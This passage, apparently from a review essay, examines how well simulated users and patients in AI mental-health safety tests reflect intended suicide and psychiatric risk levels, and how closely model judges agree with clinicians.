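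So the simulated users conveyed less risk than intended under any of these spreads, but the overall match rate doesn't show whether the shortfall was worst among the most dangerous users. There were also only ten profiles, so a flaw in one could distort the match rate. For example, if one "immediate" profile lacked a stated plan, clinicians who followed the definitions would rate it "high" every time, and that profile alone would produce about a third of the mismatches.

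A clinician can rate a case below its intended risk level even when the generator made no mistake. The intended level describes the simulated person's actual risk, but the clinician sees only what that person reveals in the transcript. If the model convincingly plays someone who is at immediate risk and hides it, that person should seem less at risk, and the rating won't match the intended level.

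Models may also tone down what they write about suicide. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe a method for generating descriptions of psychiatric symptoms in *SynSym*. They note that models asked for direct statements often avoid explicit words for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and write something like "I wish to disappear". They designed their prompts around this tendency but don't report how often it occurs. The design of the profiles may also have contributed. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) report in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that an earlier version of the simulated users was unrealistically direct and forthcoming. The team may have overcorrected when they revised it.

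These mismatches have a limited effect on a VERA-MH score. The judge reads the conversation and the scoring criteria without being told the intended risk level, so it doesn't hold the chatbot to the wrong standard. However, the test has fewer imminent-risk conversations than its designers planned, so it provides less evidence about behaviour that matters only in those conversations, such as urging the user to stay with another person. Mismatches would affect scores more directly in a test that chose the required response from the intended label, because the chatbot could then be held to the wrong standard.

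### How the judge did on the same conversations

The clinicians and four model judges also rated whether the chatbots in the 90 conversations detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, were supportive, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. The clinicians' ratings agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, the study's main judge, agreed with their consensus at 0.81.

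By that consensus, 106 of the 450 ratings indicated a high potential for harm. The four judges identified between 82 and 90 of them, for sensitivities of 77.4 to 84.9 percent, so even the most sensitive judge missed 16.

The misses didn't make the chatbots look much safer, because the judge also raised false alarms. Compared with the clinicians' individual ratings, GPT-4o was too lenient about harm 61 times and too strict 53 times. It found a high potential for harm in 98 of the 450 ratings, close to the consensus figure of 106. As in the earlier example of an imperfect judge, how closely the errors cancel out depends on how often the chatbots did badly. GPT-4o missed at least 19 percent of the ratings that clinicians called highly harmful and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the milder ones. At those error rates, if only 5 percent of ratings were truly harmful, it would report about 10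 percent.

Bentley and colleagues also compared the judge's agreement with clinicians at different levels of risk, which tests the strong claim more directly. Alpha was 0.90 in conversations that clinicians rated as imminent risk, 0.77 at high risk and 0.83 at low risk. It was only 0.33 in those rated as no risk, but there were just nine of these. On these figures, the judge agreed with clinicians most in the most dangerous conversations, the opposite of what we would expect if the strong claim were true.

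I would be cautious about that result for two reasons. 

The intervals overlap (0.81 to 0.97 at imminent risk and 0.75 to 0.90 at low risk). The groups are also based on the clinicians' ratings, so the "imminent" conversations are those where the danger was plain from the transcript. A user who was meant to be at immediate risk but hid it would fall into a lower group. The judge agreed better with clinicians when users disclosed their thoughts openly, so it may have done well at imminent risk because those cases were overt.

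Agreement also depended on the chatbot, at 0.92 in conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 in those with Gemini 3. The researchers had noticed during practice rounds that longer, more complicated replies are harder to score, and this is a likelier explanation for the gap than GPT-4o judging itself. The other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o.

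An earlier version of the judge was much more lenient. Belli and colleagues compared it with 15 clinicians on 75 conversations, and it matched individual clinicians in 41 to 60 percent of ratings, depending on the behaviour. It gave the top mark 143 times when a clinician saw a missed opportunity or a neutral reply, while both gave the top mark 162 times. The team then revised the criteria and the judge and trained the clinicians more thoroughly, so a judge's leniency on one version of a test is weak evidence of its leniency on the next.

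### Psychiatric cases that seemed more urgent than intended

The second study, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), tested whether chatbots could tell how soon a person needs care. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with a risk to dependent children. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote one case at each of four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency. A separate call to GPT-5.4 reviewed every case and sent back those whose facts didn't justify the intended level. One of the psychiatrists then checked all 112 cases and rejected none.

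Fifty clinicians recruited online gave 664 independent ratings, between five and eight per case. For 62 cases, at least 75 percent of the ratings fell on one level, which the researchers counted as a clear consensus. Ratings for another 48 were split between two neighbouring levels. Pairs of clinicians agreed 63.1 percent of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.50), and less often on cases from the two middle levels than on those from the lowest and highest levels.

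Of the 62 clear cases, 29 were emergencies, although GPT-5.4 had written only 28 emergencies in total. The published counts allow a fuller reconstruction, assuming that no clear case moved down or by more than one level:

| Intended level (28 cases each) | Clear consensus on that level | Clear consensus one level higher | No clear consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Within a week | 6 | 5 | 17 |
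| Within 24–48 hours | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Emergency | 24 | not possible | 4 |

Clinicians confirmed the intended label most often for the most dangerous cases. They clearly confirmed 24 of the 28 intended emergencies, but only 10 of the 56 cases at the two middle levels. This is evidence that labelling errors are most common in the middle of the severity scale.

Some of that pattern also comes from the scale, because clinicians can misrate cases at either end in only one direction. Suppose each clinician has a 20 percent chance of rating any case one level too high and a 20 percent chance of rating it one level too low, except where the scale has no further level. Each clinician would then be right 80 percent of the time at the ends and 60 percent in the middle. At least five out of six clinicians would agree on the right level for about 66 percent of cases at the ends and 23 percent in the middle.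 In the study, clinicians reached a clear consensus on 64 percent of routine cases and 86 percent of emergencies, compared with 39 and 32 percent at the middle levels. Much of the gap could therefore appear even if clinicians found every case equally hard.

However, random slips don't explain the ten cases that moved up. Under the same assumptions, five out of six clinicians would agree on a particular wrong neighbouring level in fewer than one case in 500. Either GPT-5.4 wrote these cases as more serious than intended, or the clinicians used a different boundary between levels.

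### Two counts of missed emergencies

The chatbots look less safe when judged by the clinicians' labels instead of the intended ones. In each trial, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, and one of 15 chatbots chose a level of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged (advised less urgent care than the case required) in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5 percent) according to the intended labels, and in 35 of 430 (8.1 percent) according to the clinicians' clear labels.

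The trials fall into three groups:

| Who called the case an emergency | Cases | Missed by chatbots | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the intended label and the clinicians | 24 | 17 of 355 | 4.8% |
| The intended label only | 4 | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| The clinicians only | 5 | 18 of 75 | 24% |

If the clinicians are right, the intended labels miss five of the 29 emergencies, and the chatbots fail on these at five times the rate of the other 24. Leaving out those five lowers the measured failure rate by about 3.4 percentage points. Including the four extra cases that the labels count as emergencies raises it by about 0.8 points, so the measured rate is 2.6 points lower than the rate based on the clinicians' judgments. Few studies give such a direct example of a labeller and a tested system making errors on the same dangerous cases.

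But the example rests on five cases, and the clinicians may not be right. The researchers recorded a specialty for only 12 of the 50 clinicians, one of them a psychiatrist, and didn't record their experience with psychiatric emergencies. The clinicians spent about 1.7 minutes on each case. The psychiatrist who approved the intended labels had more relevant expertise, but he was only one person and was checking cases from his own study.

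The clinicians and the chatbots also read different texts. The clinicians read a summary of the case, while the chatbots read a message that was supposed to contain every fact needed to reach the intended level. A chatbot that chose "within 24 to 48 hours" for one of the five disputed cases may have responded correctly to its message. But the chatbots chose "emergency" in 57 of the 75 trials on these cases, agreeing with the clinicians about three-quarters of the time. Under the intended labels, these 57 answers count as overreactions.

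The estimates are also imprecise. The 5.5 percent figure has a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 15.9 percent, which is wide because the same 28 emergencies recur across all 15 chatbots. Two cases, severe panic disorder with complete functional collapse and delirium in advanced dementia, account for 12 of the 23 misses.

Seven chatbots missed no emergencies under either the intended labels or the clinicians' labels. Among the others, switching from the intended labels to the clinicians' raised Llama 4 Maverick's misses from 6 in 28 cases to 9 in 29 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 2 to 5, but lowered Qwen3-235B's from 8 to 7. The chatbot that looks least safe therefore changes from Qwen to Llama.

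The 23 misses came from nine emergencies, none of which had suicide as its main risk. The chatbots often described a severe collapse accurately but chose a lower level because the person had no suicidal intent or wasn't violent. A test limited to suicide risk would not have found these failures, even if its labels were accurate.

Missing data were also concentrated among emergencies, which made up five of the six trials that timed out and could not be repeated. The researchers found no sign that the chatbots had refused to answer. If all the missing trials counted as failures, the under-triage rate against the intended labels would rise from 5.5 to 6.7 percent.

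### Chatbots as labellers of the same cases

Each chatbot had to assign an urgency level to every case, so the study also shows what might happen if a developer used these models to label a test set. The chatbots matched the intended level in 94.4 percent of emergency trials, 52.4 percent of trials at the next level down, 19.6 percent of trials for assessment within a week, and 46.2 percent of routine trials. In 763 of their 786 errors, they chose a level that was too urgent. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used the clinicians' clear labels instead, accuracy was again highest for emergencies and lowest for assessment within a week.

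A test set labelled this way would contain most of the emergencies and many less serious cases. There were 392 intended emergencies, and the chatbots also labelled roughly 200 trials from the level below as emergencies, so at least a third of their emergency labels were wrong by the intended standard. If a tested system handled the milder cases well, including them would lower its failure rate.

Rewriting the messages with GPT-5.4 changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the model that wrote them. It also persisted when the chatbots gave advice in their own words, without being shown the four levels.

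*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review, similarly concludes from four studies that chatbots match clinical benchmarks when risk is very low or very high and fail at intermediate levels. But two of the studies it describes found that chatbots underrated the most serious cases. In one, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini underrated the risk of the most acute veterans and overrated that of the least acute. These models are old, and the newer ones in the triage study mostly err towards urgency. However, an evaluation of ChatGPT Health on medical cases written by clinicians found that it under-triaged about half of emergencies.

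### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The clinicians in the VERA-MH study may have seen less risk because the simulated users could conceal it. In the triage study, clinicians read a third-person summary of each case, so their ratings didn't depend on what a patient chose to reveal. GPT-5.4 also had up to three attempts at each case, with a review after each, which may be why clinicians rated so many of its intended emergencies as emergencies. A VERA-MH conversation, by contrast, develops turn by turn and depends partly on the chatbot's replies.

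The top levels also mean different things. Imminent risk in VERA-MH requires a plan, a method and short-term intent, however ill the user is. The top level in the triage study covers anyone who should go to an emergency department now, which leaves more room for a cautious clinician to move a case up. The VERA-MH raters had practised on 40 conversations and received feedback, while the triage raters had only the definitions of the levels. Neither study varied these conditions, so it's hard to say which matters most.

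*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) used 60 medical triage cases rewritten in a patient's voice. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals and found that eight changed the urgency or content. Four of these softened the signs of urgency, and two made the timing between symptoms and test results less clear. The researchers replaced all eight and used the corrected set for the patient-voice results they report.

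Simulated patients with depression can instead seem too ill. In *The Average Patient*, patients assigned mild to moderately severe depression scored above the intended severity band in 99 to 100 percent of interviews scored by a model. One possible explanation for both errors is that models add too many symptoms but soften explicit talk of suicide, which would make a depressed patient seem too ill and a suicidal one too safe.

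How a developer sets severity also seems to matter. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) simulated patients with cognitive impairment by adjusting the model's internal activity instead of describing the severity in words. Human raters scored how consistently the symptoms reflected the intended severity, giving an average of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), experienced clinicians' depression scores were also close to the preset symptoms, with a reliability of 0.90 for the total score, though the study had few raters.

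Clinicians often rate the quality of simulated patients instead, which is a weaker check. In *TalkDep* (2025), two psychologists rated 12 simulated patients with depression, and the average scores differed little between severity levels. The more severe patients seemed at least as natural and fluent as the milder ones. Experts also rated the simulated patients in *DIPSY* (2026) highly across 46 conversations. A believable patient can still have the wrong level of risk, so high scores for realism don't validate a label.

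Agreement on labels can also depend on whether it is measured over whole conversations or individual turns. For *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), five psychologists labelled 662 synthetic conversations as safe or as involving a risk of self-harm or harm to others. Their alpha was 0.79 for conversations but 0.60 for turns. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to rare labels, was higher for turns (0.88) than for conversations (0.80). That would make sense if most turns were harmless, since raters can agree on nearly all of those and still disagree on many of the few that signal danger.

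## What generators exaggerate, flatten or leave out

A clinician can judge whether one generated case is believable and how severe it seems. Distortions across a whole set are harder to notice, because every case can be believable while entire kinds of patient are missing. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found this pattern in simulated answers to the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 24. Among simulated patients with elevated scores, 97.3 percent met a basic diagnostic rule for depression. But simulated patients scored 2.8 to 5.5 points higher than real people in every group Keough could compare, and 18.2 percent of them reached the treatment threshold, compared with 7.5 percent of real adults.

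### Why simulated patients resemble one another

*The Average Patient* examined the individual answers behind such scores, mainly on the PHQ-9. This questionnaire asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems, such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Seventeen models repeatedly filled in the questionnaire as a person with a stated severity of depression. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of real people with the same total score, drawn from a US survey of 41,714 adults. They matched on totals because two people can both score 15 with quite different problems.

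At total scores of 15 to 24, at least 99 percent of each model's answer sheets reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47 to 60 percent of real people's. Answer sheets from two real people also differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two from the same model. Across eight questionnaires, which also covered anxiety, trauma and eating disorders, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients.

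The paper explains this with an *information budget*, a limit on how much simulated patients can differ:

H(answers) ≤ I(persona; answers) + Σ H(answer to question *k* | persona)

*H* is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The left side is the variety across all simulated patients. On the right, *I* is the information that the persona (the description given to the model) provides about the answers, and the sum is the randomness that remains in each answer once the persona is fixed. A persona that specifies one of four severities provides at most two bits, so most of the variety would have to come from randomness. The models' answers contained only 0.29 to 0.73 bits per question, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same totals. Over nine questions, that is equivalent to 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets for the models and about 1,300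 to 12,500 for real people.

A longer persona allows more distinct answer patterns, but the models made little use of the extra information. The researchers tried 400 intake forms from CACTUS, a published set of simulated counselling clients. The forms contain enough information for every client to answer differently, yet only 43 to 68 percent of the resulting answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98 percent among real people with the same totals.

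The *average-patient hypothesis* is that models simulating patients answer each question at the level typical of the named condition and severity. All nine PHQ-9 symptoms are typical of depression, so a simulated patient with depression tends to have all nine. Atypical symptoms tend to be missing. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, simulated patients reported fainting spells 21 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for real people with the same total scores.

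People pretending to be ill didn't make the same mistake in one small study. Students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often.

### Overshooting the stated severity

The hypothesis also explains why totals come out too high. PHQ-9 scores of 5 to 9 count as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 to 27 as severe. If a model converts "moderate" to "more than half the days" (2 points) for all nine symptoms, the total is 18, which is moderately severe. Real people in the moderate band answer "not at all" to about a quarter of the questions. The models' median totals were 12 for mild depression, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe, so only the median for severe depression fell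 in the right band.

The label's wording may be partly responsible, since "mild depression" can also refer to a diagnosis, which usually requires a score of at least 10. To test this, the researchers gave two models a description of mild effects on daily life, with no severity word. The totals still exceeded the mild band in 94 percent of one model's responses and 98 percent of the other's.

Models also exaggerate symptoms when they simulate patients with eating disorders. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five published case descriptions with known questionnaire scores. All six models scored 0.7 to 1.8 points too high on a scale from 0 to 6, and the error grew with more conversation. The models could portray severe illness but not moderate illness, which the paper calls a "missing middle". In a safety test,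 a patient labelled moderate might therefore sound severe, and a chatbot that responded urgently would appear to overreact.

Haase and colleagues found almost no variation between repeated runs. But a third of Keough's simulated patients changed severity category between two runs of the same prompt, and one in five crossed the threshold between watchful waiting and treatment. This may be because Keough simulated demographic groups, which leaves severity unspecified, while Haase's eating disorder cases came with detailed profiles.

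Correcting the overshoot doesn't make the patients more varied. In *The Average Patient*, three of the four models tested with more step-by-step reasoning placed 87 to 99 percent of totals in the intended band, up from 49 to 57 percent. Their patients still reported nearly every symptom, a problem that a developer who checked only the totals would miss.

### How uniform patients affect a test

The researchers also measured how these simulated patients affect the evaluation of an assessment agent, a system that interviews patients and rates their symptoms. The agent asked one fixed question about each PHQ-9 symptom, and a second model scored the transcript. Some simulated patients received only a severity level, while others received a real survey respondent's nine answers as private background.

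The agent placed 42 to 61 percent of the patients with real profiles in the correct severity band, but only 20 to 26 percent of the patients told a severity. The four severities were equally common, so an agent that called everyone severe would have scored 25 percent. The patients seem to account for much of the gap. Five graduate students without clinical training rated 64 of the transcripts, and they also did better on the patients with real profiles, placing 56 percent of them in the correct band, compared with 35 percent of those told a severity.

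Uniform patients can also make a bad agent look good. Patients given real profiles lacked 18.8 percent of the first eight symptoms, so an agent that reported every symptom in every patient would have scored 81 percent. The agent tested correctly identified whether a symptom was present 96 to 98 percent of the time. Patients given only a severity lacked almost no symptoms, so the two agents would have looked equally good. Similarly, if every simulated user in a suicide test shows signs of crisis, a chatbot that treats everyone as being in crisis gets a perfect score.

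Using real profiles restored half to two thirds of the variation in those profiles. Profiles sampled from a statistical model of the survey answers had a similar effect, which could help where privacy rules out real ones. Some exaggeration remained in the wording. When a profile said a symptom had been present on "several days", the students rated it as more frequent in 75 percent of cases. Telling the models that people differ or adding a biography had only small effects, and larger models didn't reliably produce more variation.

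### Thoughts of death or self-harm

The ninth PHQ-9 question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. At totals of 15 to 24, 43 percent of real people reported such thoughts. The models' rates ranged from 60 to 100 percent when they knew only the severity, so they appear to exaggerate suicidal thoughts along with everything else. But the result changed completely with the persona. For seven models and the same range of totals:

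| Persona | Patients reporting thoughts of death or self-harm |
|---|---|
| One line stating the severity | 84–100% |
| *TalkDep* persona, written with clinical psychologists | 32–72% |
| CACTUS intake form | 0–20% |
| Real people | 42% |

A model can therefore portray nearly every depressed patient as having suicidal thoughts, or almost none, depending on how the developer describes the patients. When the researchers made a smaller change, replacing the severity word with a target score, the share of Llama 3.3's more severely depressed patients who reported these thoughts fell from 100 to 6 percent. One explanation is that the word "severe" leads the model to include every textbook symptom, while a detailed form may lead it to treat any symptom not mentioned as absent.

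Even where the overall rate is plausible, the wrong patients may have the thoughts. The researchers trained one statistical model on real people and another on simulated patients, and had each predict the answer to the ninth question from the other eight:

| Score on the other eight questions | Real people reporting these thoughts | Predicted after training on real people | Predicted after training on simulated patients |
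|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 5–9 | 6.3% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 10–14 | 17.7% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| 15–19 | 38.5% | 39.7% | 73.3% |
| 20–24 | 57.5% | 68.6% | 99.1% |

In the simulated data, suicidal thoughts are almost absent when other symptoms are mild and almost universal when they are severe. The link is much weaker in real people. The number of respondents at each level implies that about 36 percent of those who reported such thoughts scored below 10 on the other questions. Under the model trained on simulated patients, that share would be about 2 percent. A test built from simulated patients would therefore include very few people who have suicidal thoughts but otherwise seem fairly well, and a chatbot that looked for risk only in obviously depressed users could pass it.

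The ninth question covers passive thoughts as well as self-harm, and a positive answer doesn't mean that someone is in immediate danger. The missing group therefore includes many people at low risk, and the survey doesn't show how many people in the group were close to an attempt.

### Depressive symptoms and suicide risk

The results for these patients don't necessarily conflict with the VERA-MH study, in which clinicians saw less suicide risk than the profiles were meant to show, because the two studies measured different things. The PHQ-9 doesn't cover the plan, method and short-term intent that VERA-MH requires for imminent risk. A model could therefore give too many patients suicidal thoughts but too few of them a convincing plan.

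The two sets of patients also had different opportunities to disclose suicidal thoughts. The interviewer in *The Average Patient* asked every patient directly about suicide, while a VERA-MH user talks to a chatbot that may never ask. When asked, 95 to 100 percent of the *Average Patient* patients who were told they had at least moderate depression disclosed suicidal thoughts.

Models don't seem to leave out suicidal thoughts when the prompt clearly specifies them. For the four patient models the researchers could check in the interviews based on real profiles, the rater's judgment of whether the patient had such thoughts matched the profile every time. The models could still soften the wording, as Kang and colleagues noted, and a rating of present or absent would not show that.

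A label such as "severe depression" seems to be enough to produce depressive symptoms, often too many, but a particular level of suicide risk depends on specific facts, which must be in the prompt and then come up in conversation. This explanation is tentative because neither study measured both depressive symptoms and suicide risk in the same patients.

There are also signs that detailed personas of severely depressed patients can seem too mild. *TalkDep* gives each persona a score on the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63. When models were asked which of two patients seemed more depressed, they sometimes ranked Marco (38) below Linda (28) or Laura (23), possibly because his conversations contained too few explicit cues. When the 17 models later answered the PHQ-9 as these personas, Maria, who has the highest Beck score (40), had a typical total of only 16.8, while the two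 other severe personas scored 22.4 and 23.5. The two questionnaires aren't interchangeable, but these results show that models don't always exaggerate severity.

Developers can control what a simulated patient knows separately from what the patient reveals. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, turned clinical cases into lists of facts, each with a disclosure rule. A patient might volunteer a fact, mention it when the subject comes up, reveal it only when asked directly, or withhold it at first. Two psychology experts interviewed two versions of each of 30 patients without knowing which was which. They found excessive disclosure in 3 interviews with the structured version and 11 with a version based on the raw case. Their first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 interviews with the structured version and 24 with the other. The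 structured version had several other improvements, so the disclosure rules may not explain all of the difference. Still, developers of a suicide test could use similar rules to deliberately include simulated users who hide their plans.

### A realism check without people at risk

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) directly compared simulated users with real ones. Most of its 200 simulated cases involve one or more of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. The researchers based the cases on accounts from people who had experienced such problems. Each simulated user talks to the tested system for up to 20 turns.

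The researchers compared the simulated conversations with 50 spoken conversations between real people and a chatbot called Amanda. They split the users' words into pieces of about 20 words, represented the meaning of each piece as a list of numbers, and measured how close the real and simulated pieces were. The two sets overlapped substantially for all four models that played the users.

However, the studies that produced the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the researchers could compare those conversations only with ones from simulated users who had no risk. *K-Bench* presents the result as evidence that its simulated patients are realistic, but the comparison provides no direct evidence about the suicidal ones. Pieces of 20 words also can't reveal the problems described in *The Average Patient*, because a patient with every symptom of depression might say nothing unusual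 in any single sentence.

Clinicians then rated 151 conversations, at least three clinicians to each. They rated the severity of each kind of risk as none, low, high or imminent, and the researchers combined their ratings into a consensus. The judge, GPT-4o, rated the same conversations:

| Severity of | Agreement between pairs of clinicians | Agreement between judge and consensus |
|---|---|---|
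| Suicide risk | 65.7% | 77.5% |
| Substance misuse | 70.9% | 83.4% |
| Domestic violence | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| Self-harm | 83.9% | 86.8% |

In *K-Bench*, agreement was lowest for suicide, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent. In the triage study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, clinicians agreed least about the two middle levels. The *K-Bench* result is closer to what the strong claim predicts, but the uncertainty in *K-Bench* affects the reference labels as well as the judge. The percentages also include conversations without the risk in question, which are probably easier to rate, so agreement may be lower on how dangerous a risk is when one is present.

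The two columns aren't directly comparable. The judge is compared with a consensus, which removes some individual mistakes, while the clinicians are compared with each other, which includes the mistakes of both. This makes the judge appear to do better than the clinicians. If each clinician independently matched the consensus on suicide severity 78 to 81 percent of the time, two clinicians would agree with each other about 65.7 percent of the time. The judge matched the consensus 77.5 percent of the time, so it is about as accurate as a single clinician.

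Vowels and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, the judge's 94.2 percent agreement with the consensus on 6,751 items about the quality of the chatbot's responses. That figure excludes the severity ratings and covers all 151 conversations, including those the researchers had used to refine the judge's instructions. Agreement was 87 percent on the items about how well the chatbot explored a risk, which is where the tested systems differed most.

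The researchers chose the 151 conversations by reading what the simulated users said, because a risk in a user's profile may never come up in the conversation. They left out conversations that gave no clear opportunity to evaluate the chatbot. This avoids the mismatch between profile and transcript that affected VERA-MH. But it may also remove users who hide their risk, which would leave the judge's accuracy on those users unknown.

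On average, the tested systems scored almost as well on imminent cases, the most dangerous, as on low-severity ones (96.38 versus 96.81), although 84 of the 125 configurations did worse on the imminent cases. These scores are reassuring about the chatbots only if real people in immediate danger talk like the simulated ones, and the comparison with Amanda's users could not show whether they do.

### Cases that models refuse to write

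Some dangerous cases never reach a test because the generator won't produce them. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a set of conversations between young people and chatbots to evaluate moderation filters. The researchers listed 91 types of risk, 66 of which appeared in real conversations from 15 young people. They used models to write examples of the other 25 and to add more examples of the 66.

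The researchers could not generate data for 13 types of risk. Some of these concern how companies train or run their systems, such as using people's data without consent, and can't appear in a conversation, so leaving them out does little harm to a test of conversations. The others were severe scenarios that the models consistently refused to write. The paper names six of these, including simulated child abuse, a chatbot that starts abusive sexual interactions, and hate speech. They include some of the gravest risks on the list, and the researchers decided against writing those cases by hand, partly on ethical grounds.

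Refusals also influenced which model wrote the dialogues. The researchers planned the scenarios with GPT-4o but used DeepSeek R1 for the dialogues because it refused less often on subjects such as grooming and self-harm. A developer who used a model that refuses more often might lose many more of the dangerous cases.

The method may also have favoured obvious examples. Yu and colleagues asked for dialogues that clearly showed the intended risk. Three models then checked every exchange by majority vote, and the researchers removed conversations in which no exchange passed. The vote agreed well with human experts (a kappa of 0.82), so most of the removals were probably correct. However, if the vote wrongly removed a few indirect cases, the kappa for the whole sample would barely change.

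The platform hosting a model can also remove cases. In the interviews for *The Average Patient*, a cloud provider's self-harm filter removed Llama 3.3's answer to the question about suicidal thoughts 78.8 percent of the time when the simulated patient was given only a severity level. A direct test showed that the filter responded to wording rather than risk. It blocked all four denials that repeated the question's words, such as a statement that the patient had never thought of self-harm, and passed all four that avoided them. A developer who dropped the blocked answers would lose both suicidal patients and patients who plainly denied being suicidal.

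Such losses sometimes fall mainly on milder cases. For OpenAI's models, the filter blocked up to about 20 percent of the eating disorder questionnaires in the two most severe groups. But on the depression questionnaire, nearly all the blocked prompts described mild depression. Five OpenAI models each lost 13 or 14 of the 50 prompts in one mild group, apparently because of how the instructions were phrased.

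## Agreement among clinicians and model judges on harmful responses

When researchers use a model to judge whether replies are harmful, they check its judgments against those of clinicians. This check means little if the clinicians disagree with one another. In one study, three psychiatrists who scored the same chatbot replies agreed poorly on every factor, and somewhat less about suicide than about most other subjects.

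### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages covering ten kinds of risk. The messages varied in severity (low, moderate or high) and in how directly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. Three psychiatrists then scored the 360 replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. Two factors concerned the severity and likelihood of harm, and the other six concerned quality, such as empathy, correctness and "boundaries" (being clear about a chatbot's limits). The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and comparing practice scores.

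The three psychiatrists' single-rater reliability, measured by ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, all below the 0.40 that by a common convention marks the upper limit of poor reliability. For severity of harm, which matters most in a safety test, it was 0.186. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised this to 0.406. By the standard formula, it would take about 13 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability.

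To find where the three psychiatrists disagreed, the researchers used the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between each psychiatrist's score and the mean of all three. If two psychiatrists give a reply 4 and the third gives it 5, the deviation is 0.44. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67.

| Replies | Number | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| About hallucinations | 36 | 0.602 |
| About suicidal thoughts | 36 | 0.598 |
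| About self-harm without suicidal intent | 36 | 0.566 |
| About attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 36 | 0.461 |
| High severity | 120 | 0.552 |
| Low severity | 120 | 0.512 |
| Moderate severity | 120 | 0.497 |

The psychiatrists therefore agreed most in the middle of the severity scale, whereas the clinicians in the psychiatric triage study agreed least there. But the triage clinicians judged how urgent a case was, while the psychiatrists judged how good a reply was.

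### Clinical philosophy or scoring habits

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists after the scoring and concluded that they held different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was content with most replies that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B cared whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a cold but safe reply a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI. B also said that no objective test exists for a good response. On this view, averaging the scores produces a number that reflects no psychiatrist's judgment, and more training would not make the psychiatrists agree.

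The scores for boundaries fit this account best. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. But the scoring guide may explain part of the gap. Its description of a 2 begins with the absence of a disclaimer, and a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends professional help doesn't clearly fit any level. C may have just followed the wording, and if so, a better guide could remove much of the difference.

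The account fits the harm scores poorly. A score of 5 meant no foreseeable harm, so C, who gave the highest average scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood), saw the least harm. The paper interprets these scores the other way round, as a sign of C's consistently demanding outlook. If 5 had meant the most harm, C would have thought nearly every reply likely to cause death or irreversible injury. The lowest harm scores came from B, not from A, the psychiatrist who put safety first.

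The study also had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, and none of them scored the same reply twice. It therefore can't separate a principled difference from a lenient temperament, or either of these from ordinary inconsistency. This matters to a developer comparing two chatbots, because a constant gap between two raters cancels out when both score both chatbots, while inconsistency does not.

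The narrow range of scores also lowers reliability as measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), which falls when the replies are alike. All three psychiatrists gave average harm scores between 3.9 and 4.8, which suggests that most replies were fairly safe. Suppose the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the replies' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the ICC is 0.74. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the same errors give an ICC of 0.20.

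The extra disagreement about suicide is modest. The gap of 0.137 between suicide and ADHD would result if one of the three psychiatrists moved one point further from the others on about three scores in ten. The gap has a 95 percent interval of 0.024 to 0.256 and a *p*-value of 0.022, but the ten kinds of risk form 45 possible pairs, and suicide and ADHD are near opposite extremes. The 36 replies in each group also answer only nine messages. The paper gives no significance test for the even smaller differences between severity levels.

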